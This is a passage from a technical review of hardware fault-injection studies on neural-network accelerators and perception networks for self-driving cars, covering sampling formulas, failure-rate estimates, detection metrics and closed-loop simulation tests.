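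Fault-injection methods start at different points between the physical fault and the network's output, which affects how their results can be used to calculate failure rates. A software-level test accounts for masking inside the network but not in the circuit, so multiplying its result by the chip's raw fault rate counts faults that would never have reached the software.

### How many injections are enough

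Nobody can test every fault in a large network on every image, so engineers test a random sample. *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper on integrated circuits, proposed a way to calculate the sample size for a chosen margin of error and confidence level. The usual formula is

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) / (*t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*))),

where *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* the margin of error, *t* a constant for the confidence level (2.58 for 99%) and *p* the expected corruption probability. If *p* is unknown, engineers set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

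For a 1% margin of error and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 16,500 injections when there are 1.9 million possible faults, and only about 16,600 when there are a thousand times as many. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) compares samples of different sizes for a chip with about 1.9 million possible faults in its configuration memory. About 16,000 injections gave results consistent with those from 194,000, but a smaller sample with a 5% margin was not reliable.

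A margin of 1% means one percentage point, which is too coarse for many perception networks. If the true corruption probability is 0.5%, an estimate of "0.5% plus or minus 1%" cannot distinguish it from zero. Measuring it to within a tenth of its value requires a margin of 0.05 percentage points. The formula then requires about 132,000 injections if engineers already know that *p* is near 0.5%, and 6.7 million if they assume *p* is 50%. Some methods therefore start with a small sample and use the observed rate to decide how many more faults to inject.

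Bires and colleagues reduce the number further by using the fact that the same bit flip can be harmless in one number and disastrous in another. Their method first groups the values in each layer by how much a given flip would change them. It then assigns injections to each group in proportion to

*W* × √(*r* × (1 − *r*)),

where *W* is the share of values in the group and *r* a risk score between 0 and 1. Common groups with an uncertain outcome get the most injections, while groups in which the flip almost never or almost always matters get few. Compared with an earlier statistical method, this required on average 45 times fewer injections for intermediate values and 11 times fewer for weights. For one small network, they also tested every possible fault in the intermediate values on 5,000 images, and their estimates were closer to the true values than those of the earlier method.

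The formula covers only the choice of faults. However many faults engineers inject, the result still depends on which images they use.

### The first accelerator study

Before 2017, many engineers believed that neural networks tolerated hardware faults well because they tolerate noisy inputs. Li and colleagues tested this belief for transient faults with four image classifiers and six number formats. They had no access to the accelerators' circuit designs, so they matched each line of a software simulator to a hardware component and corrupted the values there. They injected 3,000 faults into each type of register and buffer, but none into control logic.

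The number format greatly affected how often a bit flip changed the network's output. In AlexNet, a flip in the arithmetic registers changed the top-ranked class 7.2% of the time with a 32-bit format that could hold values up to about two million. With another 32-bit format, limited to values below 32, the probability was about 240 times lower. When a format's range is wider than necessary, a flipped bit can create a huge value.

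They also estimated failure rates for a scaled-up version of Eyeriss, a research accelerator, by multiplying each component's raw fault rate, size and corruption probability. For example, its main buffer holds 6.1 megabits, and they assumed 20.5 FIT per megabit:

6.1 × 20.5 × 69.7% = 87 FIT for ConvNet

6.1 × 20.5 × 0.16% = 0.2 FIT for AlexNet.

The combined failure rate of all the buffers was about 157 FIT for ConvNet, far above the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT, and between 2.8 and 3.9 FIT for the three other networks. ConvNet has only five layers and classifies tiny images, so its result is a poor guide to a modern perception network. The calculation also assumes buffers without error-correcting codes. Some of the smaller buffers produced no errors in AlexNet after 3,000 injections, but the true probability of an error could still be as high as 0.1%.

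In their retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) collected estimates of corruption probability from several later studies. Most were between 0.1% and 1.6%, with two driving networks near the bottom of the range at 0.12% and 0.09%. The studies used different number formats and injection levels, so the figures do not show that driving networks are safer than classifiers.

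### Arm's Ethos-U55 and the ASIL D target

Tyagi and colleagues had the circuit design that the 2017 study lacked. They examined the Ethos-U55, a small commercial accelerator for embedded devices, in four sizes with 32 to 256 multipliers. For each of three networks, two for images and one for speech, they injected more than 2 million transient faults into the circuit's registers. They assumed that error-correcting codes or parity checks protected the memories.

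To compare the results with ASIL D, the researchers gave the accelerator a share of the 10 FIT limit equal to its share of the chip's area. They assumed the smallest version would take up 12% of a chip like Tesla's, which gives it a limit of 1.2 FIT. (The paper prints 0.12 FIT, but its later figures follow only from 1.2.) At 0.3 milliseconds per pass, the accelerator completes 12 million passes an hour, so the limit is one wrong output in 10^16 passes.

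All four accelerator sizes exceeded their ASIL D limits but met the looser target for ASIL B and C. Two assumptions probably make the accelerator look better than it is. The count excludes crashes, and the limits assume that the accelerator makes up 12% of a driving chip, which seems high for a unit designed for small devices. A smaller share would mean a stricter limit. However, the comparison treats every changed label as a violation of a safety goal, so the result does not mean that a vehicle using the accelerator would miss ASIL D.

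A circuit block's vulnerability depended little on its size. The block that controls the order of the calculations was the most vulnerable. The block that applies activation functions was almost as large but far less vulnerable. A wrong activation often disappears in later layers, but a mistake in the order of the calculations can send wrong data to many of them. The copying hardware was twice as large as the weight decoder but about equally vulnerable, because the accelerator seldom used it.

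Moving from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process reduced the rate of wrong outputs by a factor of 3.3 on average, because each register collects less charge from a particle. Hegde and colleagues report that chips at 7 nanometres and below are more susceptible to faults. Both findings can be true despite the apparent conflict, because smaller transistors allow many more registers on a chip and may also age faster.

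Tyagi and colleagues met the ASIL D limit by duplicating the two most vulnerable blocks and using sturdier registers in others. They report 38% extra area in their summary but 53% in their detailed results for the speech network. Both figures are well below the 100% needed to duplicate the whole accelerator.

### Single and multiple faults in NVDLA

Nabil and colleagues used their emulator to test NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design, while it classified small images. They selected signals that a safety-analysis tool had marked as critical and kept each fault active while the program ran. Single faults reduced accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%. They conclude that the accelerator tolerates isolated faults fairly well but becomes more vulnerable as faults accumulate.

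The 95% is hard to interpret as a loss of accuracy. The images belong to ten classes, so even random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The paper also describes the 10% for single faults as a detection rate, meaning the share of faults that changed the result enough for a check to notice. If each fault has an independent 10% chance of doing this, at least one of 32 faults will do so with a probability of

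1 − 0.9^32 = 97%.

On this reading, the results do not show that faults make each other worse. The 10% corruption probability also applies only to faults in critical signals, not to random faults. Thirty-two independent faults are extremely unlikely to occur at once in a car, but a single defect in a shared clock or power line could disturb that many signals.

### Circuit detail at software speed

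Most of a network's work is matrix multiplication, which programs leave to a standard library. Omland, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *API-based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN-Accelerators*, built the fault simulation into such a library. The library first calculates the correct product at full speed. The simulation then works out which part of the result a fault in a particular buffer would have affected, and changes only that part. If a fault turns the block *B* into *B′*, the corrupted result is

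*C′* = *C* − *A* × *B* + *A* × *B′*.

They estimate this is about 100,000 times faster than simulating the full hardware. They tested six accelerator layouts with ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 24,800 images per layout and one fault per image. At about a tenth of a second per image, all six tests would take less than five hours on one desktop processor.

The faults lowered accuracy by 0.76 to 1.12 percentage points. The loss was greatest in the layout with the largest arithmetic units and buffers, where one wrong value affects more results. The network and its weights were the same throughout, so a test that flips bits only in stored weights would have missed this difference. The probability that a fault changes a classification is probably higher than these figures, because faults that correct a wrong classification offset faults that spoil a correct one.

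Omland and colleagues warn against choosing a layout from these figures alone. The risk also depends on exposure, the probability that a fault occurs while the program is using the buffer. For transient faults they calculate it as

1 − exp(−number of operations × duration of each × fault rate).

A layout with small buffers offers fewer bits for a particle to hit, but it needs more operations.

Permanent faults are harder to simulate because the result depends on which multiplications the faulty unit receives. With 16 units on the chip and four needed for each multiplication, there are 43,680 ways to assign one multiplication, and about 10^46 for a program with ten multiplications. Omland and colleagues therefore proposed calculating only the best and worst cases.

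Tonetto and colleagues go further by simulating the circuit of the systolic array. The network runs in PyTorch until it reaches the calculation the fault will affect. The simulated circuit performs that calculation on a small block of numbers and returns the result to PyTorch. On average, this took only 6% longer than software-level injection. For the first layer of ResNet-50, it was on average 569 times faster than simulating the whole chip.

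This makes it possible to study control signals in large networks. Each arithmetic unit has a control signal, absent from software-level tests, that determines whether the unit takes over the running total of the unit above. If the signal flips to 1 at the wrong moment, the error travels down the column and corrupts every unit below, so faults near the top of the array are the most dangerous.

### Does software-level injection give valid results?

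Tonetto and colleagues also compared the two levels directly. They injected about 42 million transient faults into ten networks that use 8-bit numbers, using 640 images, and counted how often the top-ranked class changed.

| Network | Software-level injection | Circuit-level injection |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
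| Mean of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% |

On average, software-level injection overestimated the corruption probability more than fivefold. For a chip with 10,000 FIT of such faults, it would predict 298 FIT of corrupted outputs, compared with 55 FIT from circuit-level injection. The overestimate ranges from less than twofold for GoogLeNet to about elevenfold for DeiT-T, so dividing all software results by five would not correct them. The ranking of networks also changes. DeiT-T appears almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 under software-level injection but slightly less vulnerable under circuit-level injection.

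Esposito and colleagues found that software-level tests underestimated the effects of permanent faults. An overestimate might be acceptable in safety work, since it would lead to more protection than necessary. In the software-level tests, no more than 10% of the faults changed the network's prediction, compared with up to 31% at instruction level. The instruction-level tests also produced crashes and hangs, which the software-level tests never did, for up to 47.5% of the register faults in one network.

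The type of fault probably explains much of the difference. Circuits mask many transient faults before they change any value in the network, so an experiment that starts with a wrong value overstates their danger. A single flipped weight is too mild a model of a permanent register fault, which can corrupt a value every time the program uses that register.

Esposito and colleagues then tested three protections that all limit how large intermediate values can become. To make the comparison fairer, they measured how often the permanent faults produced wrong bits, and they flipped bits in software at similar rates. The table shows the accuracy of two networks at the higher of two error rates, up to one wrong bit in 100,000.

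| Network and place of the fault | No protection | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, weights | 67% | 72% | 82% | 69% |
| MobileNetV2, intermediate values | 67% | 51% | 59% | 68% |
| MobileNetV2, arithmetic units | 34% | 49% | 61% | 68% |
| ResNet-18, weights | 31% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| ResNet-18, intermediate values | 74% | 76% | 71% | 80% |
| ResNet-18, arithmetic units | 67% | 50% | 72% | 43% |

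For ResNet-18, Ranger gave the best result in both software-level tests, but with faults in the arithmetic units it gave the worst, well below the unprotected network. For MobileNetV2, Swap ReLU6 did best when weights were flipped, and Ranger did best in the other two tests.

These results are good evidence that the injection level can change which protection looks best, but they do not show which one is best. The paper's discussion and conclusion contradict each other about which method works best at which level, and the paper gives two different fault-free accuracies for some versions of MobileNetV2. The instruction-level tests covered only one thread on one part of the graphics processor, and nobody checked them against a beam test or a circuit simulation. Even when the error rates match, the error patterns differ, because a stuck bit corrupts the same position repeatedly while random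 flips are scattered.

Software-level injection is still useful when the faults do not need to be realistic. Bires and colleagues use it because they need a fully known set of faults to check their sampling method, and they state that they are not evaluating realism. It can also quickly find fragile layers or number formats early in development. But it cannot give the corruption probability of a particular chip unless someone has also measured which wrong values that chip's faults produce, and how often.

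### What studies of flipped weights can support

A flipped weight realistically models one kind of fault, an error in working memory that no safety mechanism catches. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with pairs of flipped bits represent this case. To turn such a result into a failure rate, engineers need the rate of uncorrected memory errors, not the fault rate of the whole chip.

The result does not extend to the arithmetic units, the control logic or the small buffers beside them. In the Ethos-U55, the most vulnerable block controlled the order of the calculations, and changing a stored weight cannot reproduce a fault there. A wrong weight in a local buffer may affect only part of one layer for one frame, whereas a test that changes the stored weight applies the error everywhere the network uses that weight.

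A manufacturer that has tested only flipped weights therefore cannot claim a corruption probability for its accelerator, or describe the test result as a cautious upper limit. It also cannot use these tests to justify choosing one protection over another for faults in the arithmetic units. A practical approach is to screen many designs with flipped weights, then retest the few best with a mixed-level method. That method increases running time by 6%, so simulation time is no longer a good reason to skip the retest, although companies that buy their chips may still lack access to the circuit design.

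## Measuring corrupted detections in images and video

Most corruption probabilities measured so far come from image classifiers, where a fault either changes the top-ranked label or leaves it unchanged. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A fault can delete one box, add fifty or shift all of them slightly, so engineers must decide which changes count as failures before they can calculate a failure rate.

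### Matching boxes to objects

Test images come with hand-drawn boxes around the real objects. As in the matching rule mentioned earlier, the intersection over union of a detected box and a real one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, usually has to be at least 0.5. A box can slide sideways by a third of its width and still reach this threshold.

A detected box that matches a real object of the same class is a true positive. A detected box without a matching object is a false positive, or ghost, and a real object without a matching box is a false negative, or miss. If a fault moves a pedestrian's box so far that it no longer matches the pedestrian, it causes both a ghost and a miss.

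### Why average precision misjudges faults

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. To plot the curve, engineers sort all detections in the test set from most to least confident and go down the list. At each step they calculate precision (the share of detections so far that are real) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Before measuring the area, they usually raise each precision value to the highest one reached at the same or a higher recall. They repeat this for each class and average the results.

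Suppose a detector finds eight of the ten cars in a test set, with confidence scores between 0.7 and 0.95, and reports no ghosts (objects that are not there). Its average precision is 0.80. If a fault adds 100 ghosts with a confidence of 0.5, average precision stays at 0.80, because detections are ranked by confidence and the ghosts come after all eight cars. If the fault instead adds four ghosts with a confidence of 0.99, they rank first. The best precision is then 8/12, and average precision falls to 0.8 × 8/12 = 0.53.

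The score is also the same whether the four ghosts appear in one image or in four. The difference matters to a self-driving car, because its tracker can often bridge a single bad frame. Averaging over classes also distorts the score. In a test set with five cyclists and a thousand cars, one confident ghost cyclist lowers the score far more than one ghost car.

Qutub and colleagues found that average precision can overstate or understate the damage from faults. When they flipped bits in the weights of the detector YOLOv3, its average precision on KITTI, a set of road scenes, fell from 89.4% to 34.4%. In the example they plot for this combination, only 3.2% of the images had corrupted detections, but those images contained many high-confidence ghosts. In the Faster R-CNN result described earlier, average precision instead understated serious losses in a few images.

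### Counting corrupted images

Their alternative is the image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection (IVMOD). It has two parts, one for silent data corruption (SDC) and one for detected uncorrectable errors (DUE):

IVMOD_SDC = (1/*N*) × Σ [(FP_fault ≠ FP_normal or FN_fault ≠ FN_normal) and no Inf or NaN]

IVMOD_DUE = (1/*N*) × Σ [Inf or NaN].

*N* is the number of images processed with a fault, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. FP and FN are the numbers of ghosts and misses in the image, each counted with and without the fault. Inf and NaN stand for infinity and "not a number".

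IVMOD also matches boxes to objects differently from average precision, which matches boxes in order of confidence, starting with the highest. Suppose two pedestrians stand close together. One box overlaps both, the left one slightly more, while a less confident box overlaps only the left one. If the more confident box is matched to the left pedestrian, the other box counts as a ghost and the right pedestrian as a miss. IVMOD uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best matching for the whole image regardless of confidence, so it matches each box to a different pedestrian.

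Qutub and colleagues tested YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on up to three image sets: COCO, which contains everyday photographs, and KITTI and Lyft, which contain road scenes. They took 1,000 images from each set and injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into intermediate values and, separately, into weights. All networks used 32-bit floating point, and the flips hit only convolutional layers.

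Bit flips in intermediate values silently corrupted the detections in 0.4% to 1.8% of the images, and bit flips in weights did so in 1.5% to 4.2%. Weight flips probably do more damage because a convolution applies the same weight at every position in the image. Faster R-CNN was near the bottom of both ranges, at 0.4% to 0.7% for intermediate values and 1.5% to 1.8% for weights. Detected errors occurred in about 0.9% of the runs when flips hit YOLOv3's intermediate values, and in roughly 0.1% or less of the runs in the other cases.

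These averages combine two very different kinds of flips, harmless and disastrous. A random flip in a 32-bit weight hits the top exponent bit one time in 32. If every such flip corrupted the image and no other flip did, the rate would be 3.1%, close to the middle of the measured range. The 16-bit format BF16 has the same eight exponent bits, so under the same assumption the rate would be one in 16. But the weights would occupy half as many bits, so the network's overall failure rate would stay about the same.

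### How badly a fault corrupts an image

IVMOD gives the same result for one extra box as for 300, so severity needs a separate measure. The table shows averages over the silently corrupted images only. Each cell gives the figure for flips in intermediate values, then the figure for flips in weights.

| Detector and image set | Ghosts added | True detections lost | Share of image covered by ghosts |
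|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 / 198 | 42% / 23% | 37% / 40% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 / 59 | 41% / 22% | 63% / 81% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 / 145 | 47% / 21% | 60% / 79% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 / 7 | 16% / 4% | 0.7% / 1.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 / 0 | 25% / 10% | 1.7% / 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 / 0 | 33% / 30% | 0% / 0% |

The last column is the more useful measure of ghosts for a planner that looks for free space. YOLOv3 produced far fewer ghosts on KITTI than on COCO, but they covered more of the image. To calculate this area, Qutub and colleagues merge all boxes into a single mask, which they call a blob, so that overlapping boxes do not count twice:

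ghost area = pixels covered only with the fault / all pixels in the image

missed area = pixels covered only without the fault / pixels covered without the fault.

The two percentages have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. A ghost can also hide a miss by covering the same area. This probably explains why flips in intermediate values in YOLOv3 removed over 40% of the true detections but only about 5% of the covered area. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, weight flips gave a missed area of 86%, which is hard to reconcile with the detector losing only 30% of its true detections and the average box size barely changing.

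In the corrupted images, the average confidence of YOLOv3's boxes rose from between 0.51 and 0.65 to at least 0.99, so discarding low-confidence boxes would not remove most of these ghosts. Faster R-CNN's confidence hardly changed, and its output looked like a normal road with fewer cars. That may be the more dangerous failure, because a simple plausibility check can reject an image with 300 detected objects but not one with two cars missing.

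The paper's most extreme figures come from flips in the worst bit positions, which in some models caused well over 100 ghosts in an image or the loss of about 90% of true detections. In every combination of detector and image set, at least 95% of the flips changed neither the number of ghosts nor the number of true detections, and produced no infinity or "not a number".

### Stuck bits in a video

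A ghost detection has to persist across frames to get past a tracker. To see whether permanent faults produce persistent errors, Qutub and colleagues ran YOLOv3 on a sequence of 126 front-camera images from Lyft. They injected 1,000 faults into intermediate values and 1,000 into weights, one at a time, and left each in place for the whole sequence. Every fault held one exponent bit at 1. They rescaled the results to all 32 bits, assuming that stuck-at-0 faults and faults in the fraction bits have no effect.

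A simple tracker worked on pixels instead of objects. A pixel counted as a persistent ghost if ghosts covered it in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. If it did not meet this condition, the tracker searched within 50 pixels for one that did, to allow for movement. At the stated 30 frames a second, 15 frames last half a second, which the paper takes as the critical time for reacting to a false target.

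| Persistent ghosts | Faults in intermediate values | Faults in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Covering more than 15% of the image | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Almost every weight fault that created a persistent ghost created a huge one. When the top exponent bit of a weight was stuck at 1, a persistent ghost appeared 96% of the time. Dividing 96% by the 32 bits in a weight gives the 3.0% in the table, so nearly all the risk from weight faults came from that one bit.

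Persistent ghosts covered up to about 83% of the image. Persistent misses were much rarer. The paper gives conflicting figures for the largest missed area: 64% in the summary, 63% in the conclusion and 96% in the detailed results.

The experiment confirms that a stuck bit can defeat a filter that relies on errors being brief. But it covers only one detector and one short recording, and its pixel tracker is cruder than those used in cars. A production tracker might reject a box that fills most of the image, or might treat it as a lorry directly ahead. The experiment cannot show which would happen, because it has no planner and the detector's output does not affect the recorded car's motion.

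### Gaps in the count

IVMOD counts a false detection above the rooftops the same as one in the car's lane, and a missed parked car the same as a missed pedestrian on the crossing. Engineers could add the object criticality model described earlier, which weights objects by distance and course.

The probability that any part of the output changes is an upper limit on criticality, but IVMOD can be lower than this probability because it doesn't count every change. It compares only the number of misses. If a fault deletes a pedestrian and reveals a parked car that the detector normally overlooks, that number stays the same and the image counts as intact. IVMOD also doesn't count shifts within the overlap threshold.

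### Separating tolerable from critical errors

An earlier approach grades errors by their likely consequences. Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018), in *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, injected faults into YOLO and an older pedestrian detector called HOG, which does not use a neural network. They compared each faulty output with the fault-free output instead of hand-drawn boxes, so a pedestrian that the detector always misses does not affect the result. They then sorted the silent errors into three classes:

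- No impact means that precision and recall both stay at 100%.
- Minor impact means that recall stays at 100% and precision is at least 90%.
- Major impact means that recall drops below 100% or precision below 90%.

One missed pedestrian therefore always counts as a major error, while a few false detections are acceptable. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues argue that an unnecessary stop causes inconvenience more often than an accident. This argument is reasonable for slow city traffic, but unintended full braking on a motorway can be an ASIL D hazard.

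Under the precision threshold, the severity of a ghost detection depends on how many real pedestrians are correctly detected. One ghost alongside ten correctly detected pedestrians gives a precision of 10/11, or 91%, which is a minor error, but the same ghost alongside two gives 67%, which is a major one. The danger of braking for a ghost does not depend on how many real pedestrians are nearby, so a limit on the number of ghosts in the car's path would make more sense.

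The share of critical errors also depends on how the fault enters the system. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues assigned random values to program variables in HOG's image-resizing step, 20% of the injections produced silent errors, all of which had a major impact. Faults injected into registers and instruction results during the same step never affected the detections.

### Transformer-based detectors

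Many newer detectors are transformers, which use attention layers to relate distant parts of an image to each other. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) applied the image-wise metric to two of them, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, and to the older convolutional detectors YOLOv3 and SSD. Their experiments ran the networks about 3.3 million times. They conclude that transformers are generally more resilient. With weight flips, for example, DINO-DETR's average precision on KITTI fell from 86.9% to 81.6%, a much smaller drop than YOLOv3's in the 2022 study.

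The image-wise rates in the two studies need converting before comparison. Syed and colleagues combine silent and detected errors and consider only the nine highest bits of each number. They report corrupted detections in 4.5% of runs when flips hit Lite-DETR's intermediate values. If flips in the other 23 bits are harmless, the rate over all 32 bits is about 1.3%, which is within the 2022 range for convolutional detectors.

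The evidence that transformers are more resilient therefore comes mainly from the side-by-side tests, which injected faults into the attention layers of the transformers and the convolutional layers of the other detectors. DINO-DETR also processes each image with a convolutional network before its attention layers, so its overall resilience may be lower than that of the attention layers alone.

### Segmentation and 8-bit networks

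A segmentation network assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) count every pixel whose class changes. They injected 155,000 single-bit flips into the parameters of a network for driving scenes and tested it on ten images.

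A single bit flip can change the predicted class of most pixels in an image. The network's last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to the score of each of six classes, and each pixel is assigned the class with the highest score. If the top exponent bit of a positive bias flips, every pixel is assigned that class. If the class normally covers 45% of the pixels, the other 55% change. If the bias is negative, no pixel is assigned that class. Averaged over the six biases, the calculated share of pixels that change is 37%, compared with 34% in the experiment.

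Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also converted the network to 8-bit weights. Flips in the weights then had little effect outside the first layer. But the conversion stored the biases as 32-bit integers, and flips in their upper bits still caused many errors. Normal bias values reached only about 2^17, so a flip in a higher bit produced a number far outside the usual range. An 8-bit network can therefore still be vulnerable through its biases, but protecting them adds little overhead because there are few of them.

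Pruning removed unimportant parameters, 99% of the total, so a bit flip was more likely to hit one that mattered. But it also shrank the network from 119 to 1.2 megabytes, leaving about a hundredth as many bits for a particle to hit. Errors in the pruned network's parameters will therefore cause fewer failures overall unless the average flip becomes about a hundred times more harmful.

In driving, a few changed pixels at the edge of a tree don't matter. Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, call an error tolerable if it changes less than 1% of the pixels and no class appears in or disappears from the image. All other errors are critical. In an unprotected network, 19% of the injected errors were critical on computer-generated street scenes and 23% on real ones. These errors were stripes and blocks of wrong intermediate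 values, modelled on radiation tests, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for random bit flips, most of which have no effect.

Even this definition can classify the loss of a pedestrian as tolerable. The real street images have about 2.1 million pixels, so the 1% limit is about 21,000 pixels, and a pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 150 tall covers at most 9,000. Losing the only pedestrian in the image is still a critical error, because the class "person" disappears. But if a second pedestrian remains visible on the pavement, the network can lose the one in the road without the error counting as critical.

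### FIERA: three perception tasks in one network

Munir used a framework called FIERA (Fault Injection and Evaluation for Robust Automotive Perception) to test several tasks at once. The test network, YOLOP, detects objects, marks the drivable area and finds lane lines in a single pass. FIERA corrupts its weights, runs it on a driving video and compares the output with the fault-free output. A run counts as unusable if any of several measures crosses its threshold, for example if the overlap with the fault-free lane lines falls below 0.90.

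In the main experiments, Munir added random noise to the weights in five spatial patterns. He describes this noise as an abstraction, not a copy of transistor behavior, so the results do not give failure rates for bit flips. He ran 385 tests of each pattern on each of five driving scenes. The table shows the share of tests that fell below 0.90 on three measures, averaged over the scenes.

| Noise pattern | Lane-line overlap | Drivable-area overlap | Share of objects still detected |
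|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Row | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Column | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Bullet Wake (clustered) | 14.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Shattered Glass (clustered) | 14.0% | 4.3% | 3.2% |

The clustered patterns were clearly the most harmful. The thesis's summary also lists the Row pattern as severe, but in the results Row did less damage than single-point noise.

The published totals for unusable runs are too low. In the city scene, Bullet Wake pushed lane-line overlap below its threshold in 73 of 385 runs, but the thesis counts only 42 runs (11%) as unusable on any measure. By the thesis's own rule, the total must be at least 73 (19%).

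Munir concludes that lane lines are the most vulnerable output and object detection the least. The choice of measures explains at least part of this ranking. If a lane line 6 pixels wide shifts by one pixel, its overlap drops to 5/7, or 0.71, and the run fails. A road 600 pixels wide with the same shift keeps an overlap above 0.99. The rule also favors object detection, because FIERA records the change in the number of detections but sets no threshold for it. A fault that adds many false detections can therefore leave the results "usable" as long as the real objects keep their boxes.

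### The same errors under three rules

Suppose eleven pedestrians are visible throughout a video, and the fault-free detector finds ten of them and reports no ghosts. The table applies the three rules for object detection to errors that last for the whole video.

| Effect of the fault | IVMOD | Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues | FIERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one ghost | Corrupted | Minor | Usable |
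| Loses one pedestrian | Corrupted | Major | Usable, exactly at the 0.90 limit |
| Loses one pedestrian but finds the eleventh | Not corrupted | Major | Usable, exactly at the 0.90 limit |

A manufacturer could thus report very different failure rates for the same chip and network by choosing a different rule. Published rates are comparable only if the studies use the same rule, reference output, number format and type of fault. For a driverless car, the 2018 rule is the best starting point of the three because it counts every lost pedestrian as a failure, though it needs a stricter limit on false detections in the car's path.

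Image-based rules cannot be used to determine whether the car would have braked in time. Zhao and colleagues rank weight bits by how much a flip changes the vehicle's acceleration or steering, which avoids setting a threshold for boxes or pixels.

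## Testing faults in a moving vehicle

Engineers need a closed-loop test to find out whether a car would have braked in time or stayed in its lane. In such a test, the network's output controls a simulated or real vehicle, and the vehicle's motion changes the network's next input. Recorded video is not enough because the footage stays the same whatever the network outputs.

### One pass around the loop

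In a simulated test, each cycle has four steps:

1. The simulator renders the camera image from the vehicle's current position.
2. The perception network processes the image with the fault in place.
3. The driving function turns the network's output into steering, throttle and brake commands.
4. A model of the vehicle calculates how it moves, which gives the position for the next image.

The cycle repeats, often 10 or 20 times a second, until the vehicle reaches its goal, crashes or runs out of time. Engineers also run the scenario without a fault and compare the results, such as collisions, lane departures and the smallest gap to another car.

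The choice of outcome affects how many runs a test needs. Because collisions were rare without injected errors, Nascimento and colleagues made 8,695 runs without them and 9,661 with them in the junction tests described earlier. The smallest distance to another car can be measured in every run, and injected errors reduced it from 8.6 to 7.0 metres on average. One type of error, a proportional shift in the perceived distances, clearly reduced this distance, but its effect on collisions could not be distinguished from chance.

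### Why the verdict can change

Suppose a car has 0.8 metres of free space on each side within its lane, and a fault makes the network place the lane centre 0.3 metres too far to the left. In a test on recorded images, the network's output is wrong for every frame. In a moving car, the lane-centring function steers 0.3 metres to the left, the network's output then shows the car as centred, and the car stays in its lane.

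Another fault might make the network output a centred position for every image. On video from a well-driven car, the average error may be only a few centimetres, because that car was always near the centre. In a closed loop, nothing corrects the steering. A car travelling at 100 km/h with a heading error of half a degree drifts sideways at 0.24 metres a second and crosses the line after about 3.3 seconds. This fault takes the car out of its lane, even though its error on the images was smaller than that of the first fault, which is harmless in a closed loop.

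### DriveFI: searching for dangerous faults

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used simulation to test two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. Their tool, DriveFI, can inject random faults or search for dangerous ones.

For the random tests, the researchers flipped bits in the results of instructions on the graphics processor running DriveAV. They made 800 runs in each of three motorway scenarios, with one fault per run, and left out memory faults because they assumed error-correcting codes would handle them. Of the 2,400 faults, 1.9% silently changed a command to the vehicle and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None of the silent errors led to a safety hazard, defined as coming within 1 metre of an obstacle or straying more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. The researchers expected backup systems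 to deal with the crashes and hangs.

Jha and colleagues say the vehicles recovered because new sensor data soon replaced the wrong values, sensor fusion and the controller smoothed out brief errors, and most traffic situations left room for a mistake. Longer errors were more dangerous. In one DriveAV run, the researchers corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive frames, or about 4 seconds. The car sped up, then braked harder than usual and recovered. In an Apollo run, an error of the same length came so late that the car did not have time to stop.

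To find situations in which a single wrong value is enough, they defined a safety margin:

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

where *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is its stopping distance. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. They considered 41 kinds of wrong output, such as full throttle or a deleted obstacle, at each of 2,400 frames. Driving all of these would have taken 615 days for one scenario.

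DriveFI replaces most of that driving with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving software depends on the others and on the previous time step. For every frame of a fault-free run, the tool sets one variable to a wrong value, predicts the car's speed and heading one step later, and recalculates δ. In four hours, it flagged 561 of about 295,000 candidate faults in three Apollo scenarios as critical. Jha and colleagues then simulated these 561 faults, which took another 54 hours, and 460 caused hazards. Nearly all were collisions with a pedestrian, and they came from 68 of the 7,200 frames.

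The 82% success rate measures how well the search finds critical faults. It doesn't show how dangerous a typical chip fault is, because DriveFI writes extreme values directly into the outputs of software modules, and nobody has measured how often a hardware fault would produce them. The results do show where a brief error matters. The throttle value accounted for 24% of the critical faults and the controller's input for 18%, but the search never selected the output of the camera's object classifier. Fusion with the lidar probably corrected errors in that output before they reached the planner.

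### Small network errors, failed missions

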